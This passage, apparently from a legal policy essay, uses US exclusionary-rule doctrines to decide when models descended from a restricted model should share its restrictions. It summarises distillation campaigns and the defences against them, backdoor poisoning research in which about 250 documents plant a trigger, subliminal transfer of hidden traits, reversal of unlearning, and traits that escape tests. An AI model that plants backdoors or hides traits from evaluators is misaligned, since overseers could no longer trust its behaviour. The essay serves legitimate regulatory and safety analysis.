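Once an authority has linked a model to P, the model's maker may reply that P made no difference because the maker obtained the same ability by a separate, lawful route, or would eventually have done so. US criminal courts accept both arguments as the independent-source and inevitable-discovery exceptions to the exclusionary rule, but the two require different facts.

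### The warehouse and the search party

On 6 April 1983, federal agents watched two suspects drive a truck and a camper into a warehouse in South Boston and leave about 20 minutes later. Other drivers took over the vehicles, and agents stopped them and found marijuana inside. Several agents then forced their way into the warehouse without a warrant, saw bales wrapped in burlap, and left without touching them. About eight hours later they got a warrant with an application that did not mention the break-in, then seized 270 bales and notebooks listing customers.

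In *Murray v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held 4–3 that prosecutors could use the bales of marijuana if the search under the warrant was "genuinely independent" of the agents' earlier illegal entry. The search would not be independent if what the agents saw inside had prompted them to seek the warrant, or if that information had reached the magistrate and affected the decision to issue it. The trial court had never explicitly found that the agents would have sought a warrant anyway, so the Court sent the case back. Justice Antonin Scalia explained that the police should end up where they would have been without the violation, not worse off.

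The defendants had warned that this rule would encourage officers to break in first and apply for a warrant only if they found something. Scalia thought an officer with good grounds for a warrant would be foolish to take that risk, since a court might then exclude everything in the building. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought the risk was slight. The same team had carried out both searches, had done nothing to obtain a warrant before the break-in, and could simply testify that it had always meant to get one. He wanted courts to rely on "demonstrated historical facts" instead of officers' accounts of their intentions. He thought the clearest case of independence was a separate investigation shielded from anything the illegal search had turned up.

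In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Nix v. Williams (Williams II)* (1984), the police could not rely on a completed lawful search. After a ten-year-old girl disappeared in Des Moines, Iowa, the police arrested a suspect, Williams, in Davenport. According to the UNC School of Government's *The Inevitable Discovery Exception to the Exclusionary Rule*, officers told his lawyer they would drive him back to Des Moines without questioning him. On the way, one of them started a conversation that ended with Williams directing them to the girl's body.

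In *Nix v. Williams*, the Court admitted evidence from a body that police had found using statements obtained in violation of Williams's right to a lawyer. It required the prosecution to show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that lawful means would have led to the same discovery. According to the opinion, a search was already under way, and one team was two and a half miles from the body when the officers in charge called off the search at 3 p.m. to join the group with Williams. The body lay essentially within the area they had planned to search.

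### A clean lineage

Clean-room software development is similar to Marshall's separate investigation. One team studies a rival's program and writes a description of what it does. Another team, which has never seen the rival's code, writes a new program from the description. If the two programs are similar, the company can show that the second team could not have copied the rival's code.

Courts have also accepted looser arrangements. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), a games company converted the code in Sega's cartridges into readable form, wrote a manual on how games communicate with Sega's console, and used the manual to write its own games. In *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), engineers repeatedly copied the PlayStation's built-in software while developing a program that let PlayStation games run on an ordinary computer. The finished program contained none of Sony's code. A federal appeals court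 treated the copying in both cases as fair use, largely because the companies needed it to reach functional elements that copyright doesn't protect.

A clean room therefore keeps out a program's code but lets its functions through. That suits copyright, but an authority worried about a hazard needs to keep out the dangerous functions instead. A team that rebuilt the parent model from a complete description of its behaviour would reproduce the danger without using any of the parent's weights or text.

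The practice is more helpful after a finding of unlawful training. Suppose T's maker had obtained P's reasoning traces through fake accounts instead of paying for them. After the authority restricts T, the maker trains a new tutor from the original base model, using solutions written by mathematicians it has hired. Under *Murray*, the authority would ask whether P's traces prompted the maker to commission those solutions, and whether they influenced what the mathematicians wrote. The traces would have influenced the solutions if, for example, the maker had chosen the problems that improved T most. The maker's case would be much stronger if separate staff did the work under a plan and budget that predated the first query to P, and if training records confirmed this.

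It should also be open about the earlier model. The Alameda County District Attorney's *Inevitable Discovery Independent Source* advises officers who apply for a warrant after an earlier search to tell the judge about that search, whether or not it was legal.

The defendants' warning in *Murray* applies to model developers too. At the prices used earlier, one training pass over a million of P's traces would cost about $7,000. A laboratory could run that pass as a cheap trial, then pay for lawful data only if the resulting tutor was good. To deter this, the authority would have to keep the restriction on the rebuilt model whenever the trial had influenced the decision to build it.

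F cannot have a clean lineage, because its weights began as P's. But *Murray* distinguishes facts that officers learned through an illegal entry from facts they learned elsewhere, and F's customer-service data is like the latter because F's maker collected it without P. The maker could use the same data to fine-tune an unrelated model, and a restriction on P would give the authority no reason to object.

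### Web text, grading and imitation

C is difficult because P's text was already on the web when C's maker collected its corpus. Under *Murray*, the later search is independent only if the illegal one had no effect on it. C would fail that test if it were applied literally, as would almost any model trained on web pages written since P's release. C's maker could avoid the problem by using only pages collected before P existed, but C would then lack information about later events. A more sensible test is whether the maker sought out P's text.

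Buying the text from someone else should count as seeking it out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) alleges that the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of users' conversations with Claude from data vendors. A corpus that includes text bought this way has a weaker claim to independence than C's, even if both contain the same number of tokens from the parent.

A developer can also use P without training on anything P wrote. According to Anthropic, Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai) had Claude judge model outputs, score and filter training data, and clean up reasoning transcripts. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June 2026, most of them to clean up transcripts. An authority that counted only the tokens Claude wrote in Zhipu's training data could miss much of Claude's influence.

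A grader may pass on little information. Suppose P picks the best of eight answers to each of 200,000 prompts. Each choice conveys at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the whole set conveys at most 600,000 bits, or 75 kilobytes. That is far too little to hold P's knowledge of virology, but it may be enough to pass on a preference, since P's choices determine which answers the new model learns from. In the watermark experiments described earlier, a teacher could leave a detectable trace through scores alone. A model trained this way would therefore fail the *Murray* test. When the concern is a hazard, the authority should test the model mainly for P's dispositions.

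The developer may instead have learned from P only that something was possible. Suppose a company reads P's published test scores, concludes that a small model can do advanced mathematics, and builds one from scratch. The new model would not fail the *Murray* test just because P prompted the decision to build it. Prompting mattered in *Murray* because the agents had learned about the bales by breaking in, whereas anyone could read P's scores. The answer would change if the company had used thousands of fake accounts to find out which kinds of problem P solved and how, then designed its own training around the results.

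### The claim that the developer would have got there anyway

A developer that admits using P to make S could invoke inevitable discovery by arguing that its own research would soon have produced an equally capable model. To meet the standard in *Nix*, it would need to show something comparable to a search in progress, such as reserved chips, licensed data and a series of earlier models improving at a steady rate. Talented staff and a general ambition to catch up would not be enough.

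The argument for the inevitable discovery exception is weaker for developers than for police officers. Marshall pointed out in his *Murray* dissent that the officer in *Nix* could not have known how a separate search was progressing, so the officer could hardly count on the exception when he broke the rules. A laboratory knows its own plans, so it could count on the exception in advance. If "we would have built it anyway" were a complete defence, the best-funded laboratories could distil their rivals' models with the least risk, because they could prove that claim most easily.

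The comparison is also imperfect because the search party in Iowa would have found the same body, whereas a laboratory working without P would have built a different model. If P has a hidden trait, S may have picked it up from P's outputs, and the model that S's maker would otherwise have built might not have had it. So evidence that a lawful model would have been equally capable does not establish that it would have been equally dangerous.

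### How much distillation contributes

Whether a developer would have reached the same capability anyway depends partly on how much distillation helped. Sokhansanj argued in July 2026 that nobody knew. He noted that DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic reported in February, yet its models were among the most powerful in China. Distillation may mostly help smaller models, or make only a marginal difference to those near the frontier.

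DeepSeek is no longer a good example of a company that succeeds with little distillation. Anthropic reported in September that it had observed more than 12.1 million exchanges attributable to DeepSeek in 14 days of July. At that rate, DeepSeek would have passed 150,000 in a little over four hours. These exchanges took place after DeepSeek released its earlier models, so they don't show that those models depended on Claude.

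The US government is more alarmed. As Sokhansanj recounts, the White House warned in an April memorandum of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities, although its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of producing open models. The two House committee chairmen express similar alarm in their joint report. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists distillation among the ways China can remain "an even faster follower". These statements are better evidence of how much data Chinese companies collected than of how far behind they would be without it.

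Experiments comparing kinds of training data come closer to answering that question. 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. A student trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%, failing about 44% more tasks. O'Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact reasoning traces in coding and defensive security work. Neither comparison shows how the student would have done without the teacher, so they measure the value of better traces but not the full contribution of distillation.

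Both companies have used these results to justify new defences. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites "early evidence" of a cut of around 90% to 99% in the data that distillers harvest. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes this as a 10- to 100-fold drop in the number of reasoning tokens extracted. In an internal OpenAI test, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to O’Shei.

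Cutting harvested data by 99% does not necessarily reduce what students learn by the same amount. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. If the same percentages applied to exchanges, between 1.5 million and 15 million would remain, which is still a large training set. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning after distillation can also undo some defences. Distillers can also switch teachers. Anthropic says that Zhipu gave up on its Fable model and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

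If distillation contributes a lot, stronger defences against it should slow the companies that relied on it. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) offers some early evidence from people familiar with the companies' plans. But it also covers a US Commerce Department rule, in effect since 19 November, that restricts Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in overseas data centres, so the table separates the two causes.

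| Company | Delay | Cause given |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release, with year-end as the next target | Partly the defences against distillation |
| Z.AI | GLM-5.5 could slip further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later | Chip restrictions |
| Moonshot | The interval between major releases could grow from six months to a year or more | Complete loss of overseas computing |

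The delay linked to distillation is thus the shortest of the three, at one or two months. One anonymous source attributes it to the defences, and only in part. Moonshot's possible delay of six months or more is not evidence about the effect of distillation. Z.AI did release another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November, but it may have trained that model on data it had already collected, so the release does not show that the company can manage without distillation.

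The two limits also interact. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a student's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can obtain and how much computing power the developer has for training. A company short of chips may need a teacher's outputs more, because they save it from searching for good solutions itself. An authority that estimated the effect of distillation from a period when chips were plentiful could therefore underestimate it under the new rule.

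Anthropic argues that distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. The experiments and the delay at Z.AI are consistent with some saving, but none of this evidence shows how much a particular model's maker saved. To show that S would exist without its parent, S's maker would need evidence about S itself, and so would an authority that wanted to prove the opposite.

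### Turning saved time into a restriction

The usual rule on inevitable discovery gives a yes-or-no answer, which fits a search that was probably hours from success but fits model development badly. S's maker might prove that it would have reached the same capability lawfully, but only nine months later. Under *Nix*, that proof could free S from the restriction at once and let the maker keep its nine-month head start.

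The head-start injunction, which Lemley illustrated with Anne's stolen invention, deals with this directly. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows such an injunction to continue after the secret becomes public. Suppose S's maker began work on 1 January, used P's outputs unlawfully and finished on 1 April. Lawful development would have taken until the following 1 January, so the court would bar the maker from releasing S until then. This follows Scalia's principle closely, because the maker ends up where it would have been without the violation.

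Choosing when the ban should end is harder if the authority discovers the violation late. Suppose the maker releases S on 1 April and the authority acts on 1 October. A ban until 1 January would last only three months and leave the maker with six months of sales it should not have had. The authority could start the nine months on the date of its order and ban S until 1 July, or it could keep the January date and take the profits from those six months. Taking the profits is fairer to customers who already depend on S, if the authority has the power to do it.

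The authority also has to estimate the time saved. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance that lawful development would have taken four months longer, a 50% chance of nine months and a 30% chance of fifteen. The chance that it would have taken at least nine months longer is 80%, but the chance of fifteen is only 30%. On the balance of probabilities, the authority can justify at most nine months.

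None of this requires distillation to count as trade-secret theft. Sokhansanj thinks a trade-secret claim would probably fail, because anyone with an account can obtain a model's ordinary outputs. He said the case would be different if distillers could obtain the full reasoning that a developer keeps private, but in July he saw no evidence that they could. Two months later, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek had obtained such reasoning. The trade-secret claim is now stronger than when he wrote, at least for those campaigns.

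### Why the exceptions don't contain a hazard

An independent source does have some value when the authority is worried about a hazard. If a developer proves that its model has no connection with P, faults found in P are no longer a special reason to suspect that model, though it may still be dangerous for other reasons.

Inevitable discovery offers no such reassurance, because S did learn from P. Suppose S gives useful help with a pathogen, and the maker proves that its own research would have produced an equally capable model by January. That may be a good defense against a charge of unlawful training, but S's help is just as dangerous. The proof also suggests that the maker can build such models without P, so the authority should look at the maker's other projects as well.

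The same applies to T, even though its traces covered only mathematics. Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the exchanges it was trained on contained little about those subjects. Anthropic attributes this to improved general reasoning but gives no figures. If that is right, P's traces could have made T better at applying any biology its base model had already learned. Evidence that T's maker could have found another teacher model for mathematics would not remove this risk.

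A delay can reduce some hazards if other people use the time. If S is good at finding software flaws, a nine-month delay may let companies find and repair many of them. But the authority should then base the length of the restriction on how quickly companies can make those repairs, which is unrelated to how long S's maker would have needed to build S lawfully.

S's maker has a better argument if people can already download a model that gives the same dangerous help, because restricting S would then achieve little. Sokhansanj wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to study whether open-weight models already give such help. The authority can check this argument by running the same tests on S and on the downloadable models, which it can't do for a claim about what the maker would have built.

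## Attenuation and good faith: has the link weakened, and who knew?

A maker who cannot deny using P can still argue attenuation (P's influence has become too weak to matter) or good faith (the maker had no reason to think anything was wrong with P). US courts developed both exceptions for police officers, and both depend partly on how badly the officers behaved. A regulator who has found a hazard in P, however, cares mainly about how the descendant model behaves.

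### How courts decide that a link has weakened

In *Brown v. Illinois* (1975), Chicago detectives who wanted to question Richard Brown about a murder broke into his apartment, searched it and arrested him when he came home, without a warrant or probable cause. They read him his rights, and he made an incriminating statement within two hours. The Illinois courts thought the warnings were enough to break the link between the arrest and the statement. The Supreme Court disagreed and gave courts three factors to weigh: the time between the arrest and the confession, any intervening circumstances, and above all "the purpose and flagrancy of the official misconduct". It repeated these factors in *Taylor v. Alabama* (1982). The Alameda County District Attorney's Office's *Fruit of the Poisonous Tree* warns that courts will almost always exclude evidence if officers broke the law intentionally or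 recklessly to get it.

The police did better in the Supreme Court's *Utah v. Strieff* (2016). The UNC School of Government recounts that an officer watched a house after an anonymous tip about drugs and saw visitors leave a few minutes after arriving. He stopped one of them, Edward Strieff, without reasonable suspicion, learned of an outstanding warrant, arrested him and found drugs. Utah's highest court excluded the drugs because it thought only a voluntary act by the defendant, such as a confession, could break the link between the unlawful stop and the evidence. The US Supreme Court reversed 5–3. It held that the valid warrant and the absence of flagrant misconduct outweighed the short time between the stop and the search. Justice Elena Kagan dissented, arguing that outstanding warrants are so common that the ruling gives officers a reason to make unlawful stops.

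*Hudson v. Michigan* (2006) added another kind of attenuation. Police with a warrant found cocaine in Booker Hudson's pocket and a loaded gun in his chair, but they had entered his home too soon after announcing themselves. The Supreme Court said the link between a violation and the evidence can be too weak to justify exclusion if it is remote, or if exclusion would not serve the interest that the police violated. The rule about announcing protects residents from violence, property damage and the indignity of meeting the police undressed, and those interests had nothing to do with finding the cocaine.

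Eric Johnson, in *Causal Relevance in the Law of Search and Seizure* (2008), traces this reasoning to the "risk rule" in accident law, under which people are liable only for harm from the danger that made their conduct wrong. Someone who hands a child a loaded shotgun is liable if the child fires it, but not if the child drops it and breaks a toe. Johnson thinks the rule suits accidents, where courts connect a wrong with a victim's harm, but not the exclusionary rule, which connects a wrong with what the wrongdoer gained. Police need a warrant to search a home because they might otherwise search without good grounds. If they had good grounds but no warrant, that risk did not come about, so the risk rule would admit evidence that courts have long excluded.

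Johnson's distinction between harms and gains matches the two reasons for restricting P. A restriction based on P's hazard should not apply to a descendant without that hazard. But if a developer pirated books to train P and then distilled P into S, the restriction should still apply to S even if the developer shows that S cannot reproduce the books, because S is still a gain from the piracy.

The table translates the courts' questions into questions about models.

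| What a court asks | Equivalent question about a descendant of P | Who might raise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How much time passed? | How much other data, or how many generations of models, came in between? | C's maker, because only 2% of its corpus came from P |
| Did anything significant happen in between? | Did later training remove what P passed on? | F's maker, after training F to forget virology |
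| How flagrant was the misconduct? | Did anyone break the law, or plant a fault, on purpose? | T's maker, who paid for P's outputs |
| Would exclusion serve the violated interest? | Does the descendant have the trait that led to the restriction? | Any maker whose model passes the tests |

P's influence can weaken only through what developers do to its descendants, not through the passage of time. Time can matter for a suspect, who may calm down and call a lawyer within a few days, but a file of weights is the same after five years on a disk.

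### Dilution and deliberate poisoning

Mixing a teacher's text with other data weakens subliminal learning. Hu and colleagues started with 10,000 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for a particular animal, and replaced varying shares of them with random numbers or numbers from an unbiased model. The student's preference changed more when more of the teacher's sequences remained.

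*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations of the effect usually take tens of thousands of examples, and treats the student's task as recovering a weak signal from noisy samples. A simple model of that idea gives a sense of how much dilution should matter. Suppose each of the teacher's examples pushes the student towards the trait by an amount s, and every example also pushes it in a random direction by about σ. If the student trains on n examples and the teacher wrote a share f of them, the average push towards the trait is fs, while the random pushes average out to about σ/√n. The signal is therefore stronger than the noise by a factor of

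f × √n × (s/σ).

If 20,000 undiluted examples are enough, a 2% share requires √n to be 50 times as large, which means 2,500 times as many examples, or 50 million, of which the teacher wrote one million. By this calculation, dilution increases the number of examples needed for transfer but never makes transfer impossible. Real training won't follow the calculation exactly. The calculation also assumes that the student can pick up the signal, which is doubtful for C because it did not start from P's base.

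Some evidence suggests that transfer can also begin abruptly. Vir and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Subliminal Corruption*, trained copies of GPT-2 on between 100 and 8,000 number sequences from a sycophantic teacher, and found that the students became sycophantic at around 250 sequences. This is weak evidence for a general threshold, because GPT-2 is small and old, and because the study measured sycophancy with a model that scores how similar two texts are. A student could easily score as sycophantic because of its wording rather than its attitude.

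Deliberate poisoning is much less sensitive to dilution. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, hiding 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each training set. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of all sizes learned to write gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Similarly, in fine-tuning, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a trigger switched off a model's refusals.

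This is probably because clean documents do not contain the trigger, so they give the model no evidence against the rule it has learned. Ordinary number sequences, by contrast, pull a student away from the faint pattern in a biased teacher's numbers. A legal exemption for models whose training data contains less than, say, 1% text from P would be unsafe, because it would have covered every poisoned model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch.

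P's text makes up about 12,000 times as large a share of C's training tokens as the poison did for the largest of those models. C may still have inherited nothing, because nobody wrote P's text to teach it a hidden rule, and most of that text probably has no consistent connection with any dangerous behaviour. But if P habitually inserted the same security flaw into a certain kind of program, 200 billion tokens of its text could easily include 250 examples. An authority should therefore search P's text for repeated dangerous patterns instead of relying on the text's share of the corpus.

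Apart from any question of blame, proof of sabotage makes it more likely that a descendant has the fault, because a saboteur chooses examples that teach the fault efficiently and may design it to survive later training. If everyone involved acted innocently, the fault is less likely but still possible. The poisoning results have limits. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened one of the triggers, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their triggers would survive realistic safety training. More complicated behaviours may also need more examples.

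### Inheritance over several generations

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B, in three separate lines. The researchers ran the usual number-sequence experiment with a teacher fine-tuned on text about owls, then had each student teach the next. Every student started as a fresh copy of the original model.

When asked to choose an animal, the first teachers named the owl every time. The next generation named it in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model never named it in 300 answers. If each step had kept only 55.6% of the previous rate, the tenth generation would have named it in about 0.3% of answers (0.556¹⁰). But most of the loss came in the first step, when the training data changed from text about owls to bare numbers, so counting generations is a poor way to estimate how much of a trait is left.

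However, the conditions favoured inheritance. Each generation trained entirely on its predecessor's output, started from the same base and used a small adapter. The researchers also chose two of the three lines because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. In another line, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter removed nearly all its data and the trait did not pass on. Real model families train on data from many sources, and nobody has yet run this experiment with such a mix.

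Traits occasionally grow from one model to the next. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) trained a series of models, each on its predecessor's output, which openly showed traits such as sycophancy or contempt for humanity. The traits mostly held steady or faded. Of 270 runs that used documents instead of conversations, only 12 showed growth of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Growth in these runs usually came with less coherent text, and small changes in the amount of data could turn it into decay. With enough data, though, one trait (an effusive, mystical style) lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing.

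Growth was much more common when the researchers kept training the same weights to prefer the model's own recent answers. It mostly disappeared when they restarted each round from the original model. An authority considering a long line of descendants should therefore give more weight to whether their maker restarted from the original model each time than to the number of rounds.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) distinguishes inherited traits from model collapse, in which repeated training on models' output degrades output quality. Declining quality should therefore not be treated as a sign that a trait is fading.

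### Unlearning and its reversal

A maker can also try to remove a trait deliberately, through unlearning. The removal is often superficial, so unlearning may be a weaker intervening event than its purpose of breaking the link suggests. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes a model that scored 64.4% on a test of hazardous biology knowledge before unlearning. After unlearning had lowered the score, researchers restored it to 64.7% by cancelling certain directions in the model's activations, without changing any weights. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) argues that common methods often leave the knowledge in place and train other parts of the network to suppress it.

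A relearning attack tests for this by briefly fine-tuning the model on some of the material it was supposed to forget. *SHRED* (2026) compares several methods that had brought a model's score on that material close to zero. After relearning, the scores rose by 0.67 and 0.47 for two older methods, RMU and NPO. The rise was 0.15 for SHRED's method and 0.05 for the model that served as the target for unlearning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) also reports a method that makes relearning harder but doesn't prevent it. An earlier method, which trains a model to tolerate small changes to its weights, gave inconsistent gains in the same experiments.

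### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh student

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a more durable way to remove a capability. They also showed why tests of a model's answers can't prove that it has forgotten something. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A student trained from random weights to imitate the English-only model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

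This suggested a practical method, which is to suppress the unwanted capability with ordinary unlearning and then distil the result into a student with random starting weights. The student learns the teacher's remaining capabilities but mostly doesn't acquire the suppressed one. The method worked for removing Korean and for removing multiplication and division, although less well when the original unlearning had been poor.

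Training a whole new student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

(1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise,

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β scales the noise. A higher α makes relearning harder but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, the method was as resistant as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas filtering requires someone to classify all of it.

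The method worked less well on a more realistic task. With Google's Gemma-2-2B, it slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cyber knowledge but lowered scores on a broad test of general knowledge by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect the distillation was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as the original pre-training. Later papers extend the idea to other settings. In *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the score of a model that handles images and text on forgotten material rose only from 29.3% to 30.6% after retraining on a fifth of that material. *DUET* (2026) distils a teacher instructed to avoid a topic. Its student resisted prompts telling it to ignore instructions, but that is an easier test than relearning.

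F's maker could hardly afford the full method. Making F took 1% of P's training compute, so a repair that takes 60% to 80% of the compute needed to retrain P would take 60 to 80 times as much as making F did. If P's developer cleaned P once and the makers of fine-tunes repeated their own training on the cleaned version, the repair would be far cheaper overall.

Distillation can fail to transfer a teacher's hidden knowledge, yet it can also pass on hidden preferences. Much of the difference probably comes from the student's starting weights. Hidden preferences pass most reliably to students that share the teacher's base, while Lee and colleagues' most resistant students started from random weights. A student that keeps part of the old weights falls in between, and could in principle still pick up a hidden preference. If someone has already identified the preference, cleaning the teacher before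 distillation may help, as it did for Blank and colleagues.

### Showing that a trait is gone

A descendant that lacks P's dangerous trait should be exempt from P's restrictions, on the same reasoning as in *Hudson*, but it is difficult to prove that the trait is absent. In the owl experiment, the researchers had trained every generation with Qwen's standard system prompt. When they removed that prompt, the tenth-generation students never named the owl in 180 answers, yet their activations still leaned in the owl direction. The researchers then took the difference between each student's activations and the original model's, and added it to the original model. At the highest strength they tried, that model named the owl in 19% of its answers, still without the system prompt. A regulator who had tested these students only without the prompt would have wrongly cleared them.

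*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* found that students can also pick up traits similar to their teacher's. F's maker should therefore have to show that F passes tests on related behaviours and under several system prompts. If the maker claims to have removed dangerous knowledge, it should also have to show that F passes after a relearning attack. This is especially important if the maker plans to publish F's weights, because anyone could then carry out the attack.

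### Good faith: Leon and Herring

In *United States v. Leon* (1984), police in California searched several homes under a warrant that a judge had issued on grounds later found insufficient. The Supreme Court admitted the evidence because the officers had reasonably relied on the warrant, and excluding it would not have taught them to behave differently. This exception depends on an objective test of whether a reasonably well-trained officer would have known that the search was illegal. It does not protect officers who mislead the judge.

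*Herring v. United States* (2009) extended this approach to careless record-keeping. Officers in Alabama arrested Bennie Dean Herring on a warrant listed in a neighbouring county's computer, and found methamphetamine and a gun. The county had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier but had not updated the entry. The Court admitted the evidence by five votes to four. It reserved exclusion for deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, and in some circumstances for recurring or systemic negligence. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that the risk of exclusion gives police a reason to keep their records accurate.

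Suppose F's maker downloaded P in January, when P was public and nobody knew of any fault in it. The maker published F in March, and in June an authority found that P gives dangerous help with pathogens once its refusals are removed. Like the officers in *Leon*, the maker did what a careful person would have done. If P's public page had wrongly named a harmless model as P's base, the maker would be more like the officers in *Herring*, who relied on someone else's mistaken record.

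But by the time a court considers good faith, the unlawful search is over, and admitting the drugs does not repeat it. F, by contrast, will keep giving the same dangerous help after people know about it. Its maker's honesty is a reason not to punish the maker, but F needs the same safeguards as an identical model made by someone who knew everything.

### What innocence should change

The maker should not be fined for anything it did before it could reasonably have known of the fault. Such a fine would only deter makers from using other people's models. Once the maker has clear notice of the fault, continuing to offer F unchanged is a new decision, and it can no longer claim to be acting in good faith.

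An innocent maker also deserves time to comply, as long as the danger permits. The authority could require it to block questions about pathogens immediately and give it three months to replace F in its customer-service product. If F's weights are public, the maker should take the files down at once, because a filter on its own website is not enough. The compliance period should start on the day the maker can read the order, a point the DeepSeek order left unclear.

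Innocence matters most in deciding who pays. P's developer can test P once, while every maker of a fine-tune would have to repeat that work, so there is a good case for making the developer pay if it knew of the fault or should have found it. Full compensation could ruin a developer that gave its model away. If 1,000 makers each spent $50,000 replacing a fine-tune, the bill would be $50 million. A more limited duty would require the developer only to supply a corrected version of P, and each maker would pay to redo its own fine-tuning. If P's developer no longer exists or is out of the authority's reach, the authority may have to choose between using public money and leaving the loss with F's maker.

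If an authority finds that a model was trained unlawfully, the maker's innocence can change what happens to the model. The authority could let an honest outsider such as T's maker keep a harmless model, and it could seek the money from P's developer instead.

### The incentive not to ask

An exemption for everyone who did not know would reward developers for not finding out. Suppose that checking a model's ancestry costs $5,000 and has a 5% chance of revealing a restricted ancestor. If the developer checks before training, it can switch to another base model for $20,000, so the expected cost of checking is

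$5,000 + 0.05 × $20,000 = $6,000.

If ignorance is a complete defence, not checking costs nothing. If the authority instead withdraws a dangerous product whatever its maker knew, and the product is worth $400,000, not checking has an expected cost of 0.05 × $400,000 = $20,000, and a careful developer will check. This assumes the authority always discovers the connection. If it discovers fewer than 30% of such cases, not checking is cheaper again. A fine of $200,000 for failing to make a reasonable check would lower that threshold to 20%.

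Courts already have ways to deal with deliberate ignorance. Under *Leon*'s objective test, officers cannot plead ignorance of what any competent officer would know. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, a company copied a rival's deep fryer and then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that such wilful blindness counts as knowledge. A developer that deletes the documentation of its base model, or tells its staff not to record where training data came from, should likewise be treated as knowing what those records would have shown.

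The checks reasonably expected of a developer should depend on how it obtained the material. F's maker chose P, so it can read P's documentation, look up P's recorded ancestors and keep a copy of both. A company that buys reasoning traces from a data vendor can ask which model wrote them and refuse to buy if the vendor will not answer. C's maker cannot trace every web page to a model, and requiring it to try would only produce unreliable paperwork. It can still keep its corpus so that the authority can search the text if someone later finds a dangerous pattern in P's output.

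Developers who discover after release that their model descends from a restricted one also need a reason to report it. If reporting brings the same fine as concealment, many will keep quiet and hope that nobody tests their model. The authority could waive fines for developers who report promptly and give them more time to comply when the danger is low enough. It should still test their models and restrict any it finds dangerous.

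## Deciding a case: burden of proof, choice of measure and release

An authority rarely has complete evidence about a descendant, so many cases depend on who has to prove what. The most detailed proposal comes from copyright law. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* that once a court has ruled that a developer trained a model unlawfully, the makers of its descendants should have to prove that their models are clean.

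### The proposal for copyright

A copyright owner normally has to show that the defendant had access to a work and produced something substantially similar. Suppose a developer trains one model on pirated novels, filters recognisable passages out of its output, and trains a second model on what remains. The second model was not trained on the novels themselves and might not reproduce a line from them. Mukherjee and Chang call this copyright laundering and want courts to respond by examining a model's lineage.

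Their process starts when a court rules that the parent model's developer copied works without permission and that fair use, the US exception for certain unlicensed uses, does not excuse the copying. The developer can lose because it obtained the works illegally, or because its model serves the same purpose as the originals and competes with them. The standard example is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), in which Ross had used editorial summaries from the legal database Westlaw to build a rival research tool.

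The copyright owner then has to make a preliminary showing that the challenged model is "principally derived" from the parent, meaning that the model materially depends on the parent. It is enough that the model was built from the parent's weights, merged with them, distilled from the parent or trained on a material share of the parent's text. If a model has separate components, a court can find that only some of them are derived. F, M, S and T would all meet this test. C probably would not, unless the 2% of its corpus that came from P gave it some core ability.

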